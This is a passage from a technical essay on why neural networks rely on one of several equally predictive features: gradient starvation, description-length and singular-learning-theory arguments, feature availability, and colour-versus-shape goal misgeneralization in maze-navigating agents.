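Starvation did not prevent this because neither module was perfect. In the post's simplified calculation, each module gives the right answer with certainty in 90 per cent of pictures and assigns equal probability to ten labels in the rest, and the two modules fail independently. Either module alone has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Together they fail on only 1 per cent of pictures, and the loss falls to about 0.023. When the authors changed the weights to disable one module, the loss of the whole network rose, although the other module worked as well as before. The loss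 therefore sloped downwards towards the mix, whereas the authors had expected a flat valley, in which switching from the mix to a single solution would not change the loss.

When two properties of a picture are perfectly correlated, how much of the error they compete for therefore depends on how much remains once the network has learned a usable detector for the first. In the two-class pictures of Shah and colleagues, the network only had to tell a zero from a one, which it could do almost without mistakes, so the photographs added nothing. Telling ten handwritten digits apart leaves more doubtful cases, and a second feature can help with those.

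The post tested small networks on two tasks of matched difficulty, and it did not report which module prevailed when digit and pattern disagreed. Its observations of another network, trained on modular arithmetic, also complicate its account. If the network simply learned the easiest piece each time, the parts of the solution should have appeared one by one, but they often appeared in pairs or groups of three.

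The Waterbirds classifier may have learned an almost even mix for a different reason. Its pretrained detectors for both features would act like large starting weights in the layered models, so training would eliminate the error before either feature gained a large lead.

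## The Occam argument and its weak points

Gradient starvation and compounding growth explain exclusive reliance by following the weights through training. The Occam argument skips the steps and compares the finished models. It takes its name from Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that prefers the simplest of several explanations that fit the facts equally well. It has three premises and a conclusion:

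1. The proxy, the intended goal and every hybrid of the two fit the training data equally well.
2. Among models that fit equally well, training favours those with shorter descriptions.
3. The description of a hybrid must specify both features and a rule for combining them, while a pure follower needs only one feature.
4. Training therefore produces the simpler of the two pure followers, and no hybrid.

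Whether that simpler feature is the proxy or the intended goal makes no difference to the argument.

### A worked example in bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a model in a given code. Suppose the proxy takes 100 bits and the intended goal takes 120. A hybrid needs both, plus a rule for combining them. If the rule is a choice among 32 mixing weights, it takes 5 bits, which brings the hybrid to 225 bits, minus any bits saved where the proxy and the goal share parts.

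The usual way to turn lengths into probabilities is to give each model a prior weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Training data eliminate the models that don't fit and leave the ratios between the others unchanged. The proxy is then 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the intended goal and 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) times as probable as the hybrid.

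Small differences in length matter less. If the proxy is one bit shorter than the goal, the model learns the proxy only two times in three, and if their lengths are equal, it learns each half the time. The probability of a hybrid is negligible in both cases. For two equally simple features, the Occam argument therefore implies that the model learns one of them at random in each training run, rather than the compromise predicted by the even-mix argument.

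### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

The most direct evidence for premise 2 comes from untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, roughly 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

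Some functions appeared very often, although almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all were equally likely. The frequent ones were all simple by a measure taken from data compression. Extrapolating from the frequencies, the researchers estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude.

They explain this with a general bound on the probability of a function *f*:

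P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*).

K(*f*) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given kind of network. The bound sets only an upper limit on probability, so complicated functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Functions drawn at random usually have probabilities close to this limit, but the bound does not guarantee that a particular 100-bit proxy is more probable than a particular 120-bit goal.

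The strength of the bias also matters, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found by varying it. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible functions. In an ordinary network, it also roughly halves the probability of each function, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. When the researchers drew the weights from a much wider range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but there were so many complex functions that a random network was more likely to be complex. In the worked example, a prior that fell half as fast would make the proxy about a thousand times as likely as the goal, instead of a million times.

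They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. The other 64 resemble the empty cells in the grid of colours and shapes, because the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly differ only there. The strongly biased network did much better on the held-out inputs when the true function was simple. The function it learned most often was typically simpler than the true one, as premise 2 predicts when a simpler rule also fits the data.

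Trained networks might still have biases that random ones lack. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network on the same data and counted how often the copies learned each function. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two agreed closely for several types of network and data set, with small differences between optimizers. This suggests that the bias toward simple functions in gradient descent comes mostly from the network's architecture. However, the researchers told functions apart by their labels on ordinary test examples, which reveal little about cases where the proxy and the intended goal conflict.

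The idea that training samples from the weights that fit the data is probably too strong. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider it likely to be false for real networks but find a weaker version reasonable, in which the volume of each separate low-loss region determines how often training ends there. That version would not predict which mix of colour and shape the model learns in the α example, because all the mixes lie in one connected low-loss region.

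Their measurements also show that researchers are far from being able to check the worked example in a language model. They estimate the chance of drawing a close copy of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, from its random starting distribution at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. Their simplest estimator is typically wrong by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version does better but is still too imprecise to detect a 20-bit difference between two features.

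### When more data changes the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn premise 2 into a prediction about the size of the training set. Imagine sending the labels of *N* pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first describes a model, then pays extra bits wherever the model predicts the labels badly. Leaving out a term that is the same for every model, the total cost is

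*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the length of the model's description and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible prediction. The theory is that a network learns whichever model has the lowest total.

With perfect correlation, the proxy and the goal both predict every label, so *D* is zero for both. The proxy takes 100 bits to describe and the goal takes 120, so the proxy has the shorter total description no matter how many more pictures of the same kind are added.

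With imperfect correlation, the proxy's cost grows with *N* and the goal's does not. The goal wins once the proxy's extra cost exceeds 20 bits. If the proxy's model assigns its predictions the right level of confidence, the switch comes at these points:

| Proxy is wrong on | Extra bits per example | Goal wins after about | Proxy's expected errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of examples | 0.47 | 43 examples | 4.3 |
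| 1% | 0.081 | 250 examples | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,750 examples | 1.8 |
| None | 0 | Never | 0 |

The number of examples needed varies fortyfold, but the number of errors hardly changes. This fits the finding from the 37 text features that the number of counterexamples mattered, rather than their share of the data.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. A small network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always matched the right answer, while colour matched it 75 per cent of the time but was easier to learn. As the theory predicted, networks followed colour when they had few training pictures and the digit when they had many.

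In another setting, more data made the network worse at the intended task. The digit was now the simpler feature, but it predicted only 85 per cent of the labels because some had been changed at random. A strip of pixels at the edge of the picture showed how to interpret the colour, and the two together predicted every label, but using them required memorizing 100 different strips. With intermediate amounts of data, the simplicity bias led networks to follow the digit. They switched to the strip and colour once they had enough data to justify the extra complexity.

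The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and different numbers of strips, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the formula as a description of these networks, but the way the researchers measured *L* makes the result less surprising. They trained the same kind of network on one feature at a time, using more and more examples, and added up the network's extra loss before it had learned the feature. A feature is "simple" in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature in isolation predicts when it will use that feature over a competing one. It doesn't explain why some features take fewer examples to learn.

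The formula predicted sudden switches, but the real networks shifted gradually and partly used both features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues compared only candidates that use separate features, so their calculation could not have selected a hybrid.

An earlier experiment gives a reason for caution about large data sets. Harshay Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complicated ones, so using it required about 0.1 extra bits per example, or 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. The networks kept using it anyway. The training sets may have been too small to make the networks switch to the complicated features, but the exceptions they memorized also took bits to encode.

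Perfect correlation between features does not guarantee that *D* is zero, either, because the detectors can make mistakes. In the simplified calculation for the digits and patterns in the last section, a second module reduced the loss from about 0.33 bits per picture to 0.03. If adding that module and a combining rule takes 125 bits, the hybrid needs fewer bits in total than the single feature after about 420 pictures, so more data can favour a hybrid even when the two features never disagree.

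### One draw and the average of many

Suppose the colour rule and the shape rule each take 100 bits to describe. Bayesian reasoning then gives each rule half of the remaining weight, and the average of their predictions behaves exactly like an even mix. The even-mix argument can therefore look like a consequence of good statistics.

A training run, though, returns one set of weights rather than the average. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior land in a given minimum of the loss with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum. If training resembles such a draw, as the 2020 results of Mingard and colleagues suggest, different runs can land in different minima by chance. Training many networks and averaging their outputs could produce the even mix.

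The distinction hardly matters when one feature is much simpler. If the proxy takes 100 bits to describe and the goal takes 120, even the average gives the proxy's answer on conflict cases with a probability of about 99.9999 per cent. Roughly one run in a million would follow the goal.

Sampling alone, however, does not ensure that each draw relies on only one feature. To estimate the Bayesian frequencies, the 2020 study treated its networks as infinitely wide, which makes them behave like the kernel-regime models of the last section. With a squared loss, the score for any one picture follows a bell curve across draws. If colour and shape are equally strong, the curve for a red square peaks at zero, and nearly every draw gives some weight to both features. Draws will rely on one feature exclusively only if the prior concentrates its weight on rules that do so, which means the argument depends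 on premise 3.

### Counting the mixes

The same reasoning also seems to support hybrids. Only one solution follows colour alone (α = 1) and only one follows shape alone (α = 0), but infinitely many mixes lie between them. If training picks at random from all the solutions, it should almost always pick a hybrid.

Premise 3 supplies the reply, since a network has to build both detectors before it can mix them. Suppose *k* bits specify the mixing weight. There are then 2*ᵏ* hybrids, each with a prior weight of 2^−(220 + *k*), and their combined weight is

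2*ᵏ* × 2^−(220 + *k*) = 2^−220.

A finer scale of mixing weights adds hybrids but makes each one proportionally less likely, so their combined probability doesn't depend on *k*. The 100-bit proxy is still 2¹²⁰ times as likely as all the hybrids together.

If a network follows colour alone, the weights that could have formed a shape detector can take almost any value, but a network that uses both colour and shape needs them set correctly. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* extends this intuition to trained agents' goals and suggests that a simpler goal fixes fewer parameters, so it occupies a higher-dimensional region of parameter space.

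The reply fails when both detectors exist already. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, studied circuits made of randomly chosen logical operations, which also tend strongly towards simple functions without any training. With two inputs and one intermediate layer, there are 4,096 ways to fill in the operations. If the inputs are "red" and "round", the four rules that fit the training grid arise this often:

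| Rule | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Follow colour | 168 |
| Follow shape | 168 |
| A only if red and round | 216 |
| A if red or round | 216 |

A random circuit that fits the training data is a logical hybrid of colour and shape 56 per cent of the time. In these circuits, a function is simple if it gives the same answer to most inputs, whether or not it uses both features. The hybrid "A only if red and round" is simpler by this measure than "follow colour", because it answers A to one of the four kinds of object rather than two. A preference for simplicity therefore does not by itself imply a preference for using only one feature.

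### When a hybrid is cheap

Real features often share computation. A network may have to find an object in the picture before it can recognize the object's colour or shape. Suppose finding it takes 90 bits, colour another 10, and shape another 30. The proxy and the goal still take 100 and 120 bits, but the hybrid takes 90 + 10 + 30 + 5 = 135.

| Bits shared | Length of hybrid | Proxy's lead over hybrid | Goal's lead over hybrid |
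|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 4 × 10³⁷ to 1 | 4 × 10³¹ to 1 |
| 90 | 135 | 34 billion to 1 | 33,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 125 | 34 million to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The last row shows the limiting case, in which the goal's detector contains everything the proxy needs. Even then, the hybrid's description includes the proxy's, so it cannot be shorter. Sharing greatly reduces the penalty on hybrids, but a simplicity prior still favors the proxy if its description is 20 bits shorter than the goal's.

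Pretraining can also remove that lead. If a model already detects both features, the relevant length is the number of bits needed to describe the change to the model, and selecting either detector might take only a few. Marty and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, pretraining makes complex solutions available with less data. In such a model, the proxy, the goal and the hybrid may be within a few bits of each other, so the Occam argument no longer gives a strong reason to expect a pure follower. This would make the almost even mix in the pretrained Waterbirds classifier much less surprising.

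A rule can also depend on two features without representing either separately. For example, a classifier that compares each new picture with the average training picture of each class responds to colour and shape together. Its description contains two stored pictures and a measure of similarity, and might be shorter than that of a shape detector. Premise 3 assumes that a hybrid consists of two detectors and a combining rule, but a network might implement it differently.

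### The choice of code

These lengths all depend on the language used for the description. In a programming language with a built-in command for recognizing circles, shape might take 10 bits and colour 100. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound is useful for very long descriptions, but if the translator takes thousands of bits, it can't show that a 20-bit gap in one language also holds in the other. A commenter on *Simple versus Short*, a post about simplicity and Bayesian statistics, complains of getting only evasive answers when asking which language defines the supposed simplicity of neural networks.

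In the digit-and-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, gradient descent favoured the digit, although in most languages it takes far fewer bits to describe ten pixel positions than to describe how to read handwriting. Making the pixel brighter increased its influence without shortening the rule "read the label from the pixel's position". A code based on the network's own weights could account for the effect of brightness, because a faint pixel needs larger or more precisely set weights. But no code that depends on the architecture alone can explain why the Muon optimiser favoured the pixel when gradient descent favoured the digit.

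*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) defines a code of this kind, which assigns shorter descriptions to functions that a larger volume of weights can produce. The code is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory measures complexity by the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

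A single weight *w* shows what this means. If the extra loss is *w*², the weight can move by up to √ε in either direction, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, there is more room to move and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for *n* training examples, the cost of describing the model in their code grows as

λ log *n*,

plus smaller terms. With a million examples, log *n* is about 20 bits. The first weight therefore costs about 10 bits, the second costs 5 and the unused one costs nothing.

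The learning coefficient λ supports premise 3 when a network has to build its detectors. For example, a shape detector might work only if ten weights have exactly the right values. In a network that follows colour alone, those ten weights can take any values, provided that the one weight connecting the detector to the output is zero. In a hybrid, all ten must be right, although a change in the connecting weight can be offset by a change in the weight for colour. The hybrid therefore has nine more constraints on its weights, which add 4.5 to λ, or about 90 bits for a million examples. If both detectors already exist, however, perfect correlation leaves only the sum of their output weights to fix, so every mix has a λ of ½, the same as either pure feature.

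In the formula with a fixed *L*, the gap between two perfectly correlated features stays at 20 bits regardless of the amount of data. Under this measure, the gap grows with the logarithm of *n*, so more data increasingly favor the solution with the smaller λ. With few examples, lower-order terms can outweigh this difference and favor a different solution.

*Simple versus Short* argues that two programs of equal length, with equally good predictions, can receive different weight in Bayesian statistics. For example, if a machine sometimes misreads a symbol of its program, a program that still gives the right output after such an error has a lower learning coefficient than one that fails, and so receives more weight. A hybrid can have some of this robustness, because a working shape detector can make up for a fault in the colour detector on any training picture. A preference for error correction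 might therefore reduce the penalty on hybrids. The post leaves open whether neural network training has such a preference.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection between λ and compression on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress without losing performance. When compression meant storing each weight less precisely, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of a whole model's complexity, but it doesn't show which of two features a model will use. The estimates also can't be checked directly, because the true value of λ for a large language model is unknown.

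### Where Occam and competition come apart

The Occam argument can explain results obtained without gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose describe earlier experiments with "Guess & Check", a method that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On the very simple tasks tested, these networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Guess & Check has no training steps during which features could compete for a shrinking error, so any preference in these networks must come from how many weight settings produce each function.

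The Occam argument also explains the effect of extra data through a single trade-off between a model's length and its errors. Models of competition between features can show how a feature learned early leaves little error for other features to reduce, but they do not give a simple formula for how much data is needed before a more complicated feature takes over.

Competition explains why the starting weights and the optimizer matter. Shah and colleagues trained one network on complicated features first, then on the same final data set as a network with random starting weights. The lengths of the finished models' descriptions cannot explain why the two networks came to rely on different features, unless the code used to describe them depends on the starting weights.

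The two explanations agree most often when a network starts from small random weights and one feature is much easier than the other. The simpler feature then tends to be both faster to learn and shorter to describe, and adding a detector for the other feature lengthens the description while hardly reducing error. The Occam argument doesn't firmly predict the result of a single run when the two features are nearly equal in difficulty, or when a pretrained model already detects both. The result then depends more on the starting weights and the training method.

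## What makes a feature simple for a network

The explanations so far all predict that a network will learn the simpler or faster-growing feature. That prediction is circular if the only evidence that colour is simpler than shape is that networks learned colour. To test it, researchers have to measure simplicity without relying on which feature a network learns when both are available. Harshay Shah and colleagues did this with LMS-5 by fixing the number of cuts for each feature in advance, so their result could have proved the prediction wrong.

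Photographs and sentences don't come with a count of cuts, so researchers have tried several other measures:

| Measure | How to obtain it without a contest | Depends on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the decision boundary | Count the cuts that separate the classes | No |
| Description length | Count bits in a chosen code, or find the smallest network that can learn the feature | Yes, if the code does |
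| Size of the signal | Measure how many pixels the feature covers or how large its values are | No |
| Learning speed | Count the steps or examples needed when only this feature predicts the label | Yes |
| Existing representation | Measure how strongly the feature affects the activations before training | Yes |

Learning speed is the easiest of these measures to misuse. If both features predict the label during training, learning one first is already part of the model's preference for it, so it can't explain that preference. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by training on one feature at a time.

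### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built data sets that let them vary the two independently. Every example starts as two numbers, one per feature, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The sign of each number indicates which class that feature predicts. They then multiply each number by that feature's own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and add the two resulting vectors to form the network's input.

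They made a feature more available by amplifying it (multiplying its contribution to the input). They could make it less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which leaves the information intact but harder to recover. To measure reliance, they tested each trained network on a 30-by-30 grid of feature values. A network scores +1 if it follows only the more available feature and −1 if it follows only the other. The network's bias is its score minus that of the statistically best classifier.

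When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew as the researchers added layers, which fits the earlier calculations for layered models.

These features are not perfectly correlated. With the settings that Hermann and colleagues used, two features that are each 90 per cent reliable disagree on about 12 per cent of the training examples. This probably explains why linear networks showed little bias in the experiments, although scale had a large effect in the two-weight model. A linear network can offset a difference in scale by changing its weights, and training on the examples where the features disagree pushes it to do so. If the features were perfectly correlated, there would be no such examples to push the weights that way.

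The paper also proves that linear networks are unbiased, but its definition of bias is narrow. A network is biased if rescaling one feature changes the pattern of predictions more than rescaling the other. In a linear network, neither change alters the pattern under this definition. But in the paper's formula for the linear prediction, each feature's influence is proportional to the square of its amplification. Two equally predictive features with amplifications of 2 and 1 therefore have 80% and 20% of the influence, as in the two-weight model.

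Another theorem predicts that very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, will be biased towards the more amplified of two equally predictive features. The theorem relies on an approximation of how these networks behave, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size in an ordinary network.

In pictures, making a feature cover more pixels has a similar effect to amplifying it. The researchers drew a circle and a square in each picture and let the colour of each shape indicate the class. A standard image classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour when both were equally predictive, and still favoured it when it was somewhat less reliable. Since both features were colours, the preference came from the shape's size rather than from one kind of property being simpler than another.

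### The smallest network that can learn a feature

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used drawings of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each perfectly predicted one of three labels. They trained three types of network ten times each, then tested them on pictures in which the features disagreed. Colour had the most influence in all three. Two of the network types scored close to 100 per cent when colour determined the right answer, and about 33 per cent, or chance, when any other feature did. The third, ResNet-20, was also influenced somewhat by size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size became the dominant feature.

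To measure simplicity separately, they trained narrower and wider versions of ResNet-20 on one feature at a time and recorded how many weights a network needed to bring its training error below 1 per cent. The number of weights is a rough stand-in for description length.

They also measured the width of each feature's basin of attraction. They started with a network that used only that feature, moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction, and retrained it on pictures where all the features agreed. The basin was wider if they could move the weights further and the network still ended up using the same feature.

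| Feature | Weights needed | Rank by weights (fewest first) | Rank by basin (widest first) | Rank in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two measures rank size and shape differently. Shape is simpler by basin width, but size is simpler by number of weights and also ranks higher in the contest. This may be because networks pushed out of either basin gradually came to use colour, so the basin test shows how easily colour displaces size or shape, not which of those two would win against the other. The number of weights predicts the contest better here, and it is also the more independent measure because it doesn't require the network to choose between features.

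However, a feature that needs few weights in ResNet-20 may need many in another type of network. The agreement across the three types suggests that colour is simple for a wide range of networks, but the weight counts come only from ResNet-20.

Scimeca and colleagues then took pairs of trained networks that used different features and joined each pair by a curve through the space of possible weights, along which the training loss stayed near zero. For most of each curve, the answers on conflict cases followed a single feature, and the switch between features was abrupt. But a network that uses a weighted sum of both features can give the same answers as one that uses a single feature, so this doesn't show that hybrids are rare among the solutions.

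On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three dominated. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Using a mix of the three labelled features could also contribute to why no single feature dominated.

### One boundary in two orientations

The number of pieces in a boundary shows how hard it is to learn only if the same shape is equally hard to learn wherever it lies in the input. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) describes a case where it isn't. The two classes form two circles, one inside the other, on a plane in a space of many dimensions, and the other dimensions contain only noise. A circular boundary between the circles separates the classes, and tilting the plane doesn't make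 that boundary more complicated.

A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input, learned the boundary in any orientation if the network was wide enough. ResNet-18, a much larger network designed for images, seldom learned it when the researchers chose the plane at random. When ResNet-18 couldn't learn the boundary, it reduced its training loss by fitting noise in other dimensions, and so failed on new examples.

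Movahedi and colleagues trace this to a property they can measure before training. They give a network many sets of random weights and measure how much its output changes when the input shifts slightly in each direction. For ResNets, the output hardly changes in some directions. They hypothesize that training can't bend the decision boundary in those directions, and support this with calculations for simple networks at the start of training and experiments on trained networks.

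These experiments have only one useful feature, so they don't test which of two useful features a network would learn. They do show that a feature can be equally predictive and need the same boundary in two data sets, yet be easy for a network to learn in one and almost impossible in the other.

### Learned first but represented less strongly

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* studies networks trained to report several independent features through separate outputs, so a network had to learn all of them rather than one in place of another. In the first experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

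The network learned both features perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers also counted the variation due to every pattern of the four inputs behind the hard feature, since a network can compute that feature in many ways.

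Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them. The measure itself accounts for part of this gap. If two features shift the activations equally far, the rarer one explains only 36 per cent as much variation, because it is absent from most examples.

When a feature is present in half the examples, the variation it explains is proportional to the square of how far it shifts the activations. That square determines which of two perfectly correlated features a simple linear probe relies on more. In later training, a network could therefore rely more on a feature that it learned early or that was easy to compute, even if it detects both features without error.

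But the feature a network learns fastest isn't always the one it represents most strongly. When the researchers trained image classifiers to report an object's colour, texture and shape, the classifiers learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour also had the strongest representation in networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape had the strongest representation. Someone predicting the result of further training on a ResNet would therefore choose colour based on learning speed, but shape based on the existing representation. The experiment didn't test which prediction is right.

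The shape result also did not hold in another task, which had three objects in each picture and two possible answers per question. There, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the simple networks with binary inputs, combining moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) with the Adam optimizer even gave the hard feature a slight advantage.

### Changing the activation function

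The activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit, also affects which features are simple for a network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for new activation functions automatically. They trained a network with a fixed function, adjusted the function to improve the network's results on separate validation images, and then repeated the process with new random weights.

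One experiment used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the correct label out of ten. An ordinary ReLU network trained on these pictures relied on the digit. When only the photograph indicated the right answer, its accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance. A network trained on the same pictures, but with an activation function tuned for the photographs, relied on the photographs much more.

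In the validation pictures used for tuning, however, only one feature predicted the label: the digit in one set and the photograph in the other. The tuned activation function therefore carried information that the training pictures lacked, much as counterexamples would. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digits. Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple features depends on the match between the data and the architecture, and that gradient descent doesn't make it inevitable. Their result also shows that a description-length code can't fully explain which feature the network learns if it ignores the activation function.

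### Agents trained to reach a yellow line

Judging a feature's simplicity by eye can be misleading. For example, in 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found a flaw in the test. The program shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The agents may often have gone to the gem because they couldn't see the line.

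They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that remained visible. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each in the same 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. In about 20 per cent of mazes, competent agents crossed one object by accident on the way to another, so an agent that reached one object first 80 per cent of the time was counted as fully preferring it.

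Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate. If the agents had simply learned "yellow" or "line", changing the line from one non-yellow colour to another shouldn't have mattered so much.

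The explanation lies in how the program stores colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the three channels contain the following:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
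| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

An agent that finds its goal through the green channel gets the same signal from a green line as from the yellow line in training, so it goes to the green line and appears to follow shape. An agent that uses the red channel can't detect the green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. Each agent learned to detect the yellow line through one channel, and either channel was enough in training.

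The first mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why the red line attracted fewer agents than the green one. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colours became much more alike. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they relied on a mix of both channels, even though the two signals were redundant.

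If the channel fully explains the agents' preferences, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were fairly strongly related, but the relationship accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

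Another result doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 more agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. They expected no split, because the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents went to each, which the researchers say they cannot explain. Some agents may have learned the shape of the line and others the absence of green, but no experiment tested this.

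### Outliers among 512 agents

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each one with 11 different pairs of objects. Again, only the seed changed. Most of the unusual agents they found differed in how they responded to colour:

- Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- One had no colour preference and navigated well in every test.
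- One did worse than random movement when both lines had only a single channel.
- One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. No other agent did this.

Searching so many results will always turn up something odd, and the researchers think one apparent outlier is probably a statistical accident. But a strong preference is unlikely to be noise in the test, because with 1,000 mazes per pair, chance would typically move a result by less than two percentage points.

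The seed set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also warn that the mazes may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything general about colour or shape. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a real preference for one over the other.

### When the intended goal is easier

The channels in the maze come from an arbitrary choice of encoding. The program could instead have stored each pixel as hue, saturation and brightness. Pure red, green, blue and yellow all have maximum brightness in the usual version of that system, so an agent that used only brightness would have treated all four lines alike. The maze would have looked the same and the designers' goal would not have changed, but a different proxy would have been easy to learn.

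When the intended goal is the easier feature, the network learns it through the same kind of accident. If the designers of the shape drawings had wanted a colour detector, training would have produced one, even though shape, size and orientation fitted the labels equally well.

Designers can sometimes deliberately shift a network's reliance from the proxy towards the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on the Waterbirds pictures, with the bird as the intended feature, and found that the background influenced the classifiers more than its ability to predict the label justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background each improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed. These changes don't require labelled examples of such disagreement, but the designers have to know which part of the picture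 is the proxy.

### What pretraining on text may change

Pretraining can make a complicated feature easy for a language model to use if the feature helps predict the next word. People write a lot about honesty, harm and what others want, so pretraining could make an intended goal involving these easier to learn than it would be from random weights. It also strengthens possible proxies, such as the language a passage is written in, which affects the prediction of almost every word in the passage, far more than the truth of a particular claim does.

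The evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes largely from the small networks that first learned a complicated feature. Lying ranked near the bottom of the 37 text features, so pretraining had not made honesty as available as more obvious properties of the text.

None of these experiments compares the same pair of text features with and without pretraining on human writing. Researchers could test the effect of pretraining directly by repeating the experiments on models pretrained on different collections of text, such as one that includes discussions of lying and one with most of them removed. If the choice of text changed which feature was easier to learn, it would be another way to make the intended goal the easier one.

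## From features to the goals of trained agents

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so a single picture where the features conflict can show which one it follows. An agent takes many actions, and its goal is the outcome it keeps moving toward when the starting point and obstacles change. An observer has to infer that goal from the agent's behaviour, and several goals may explain the same path.

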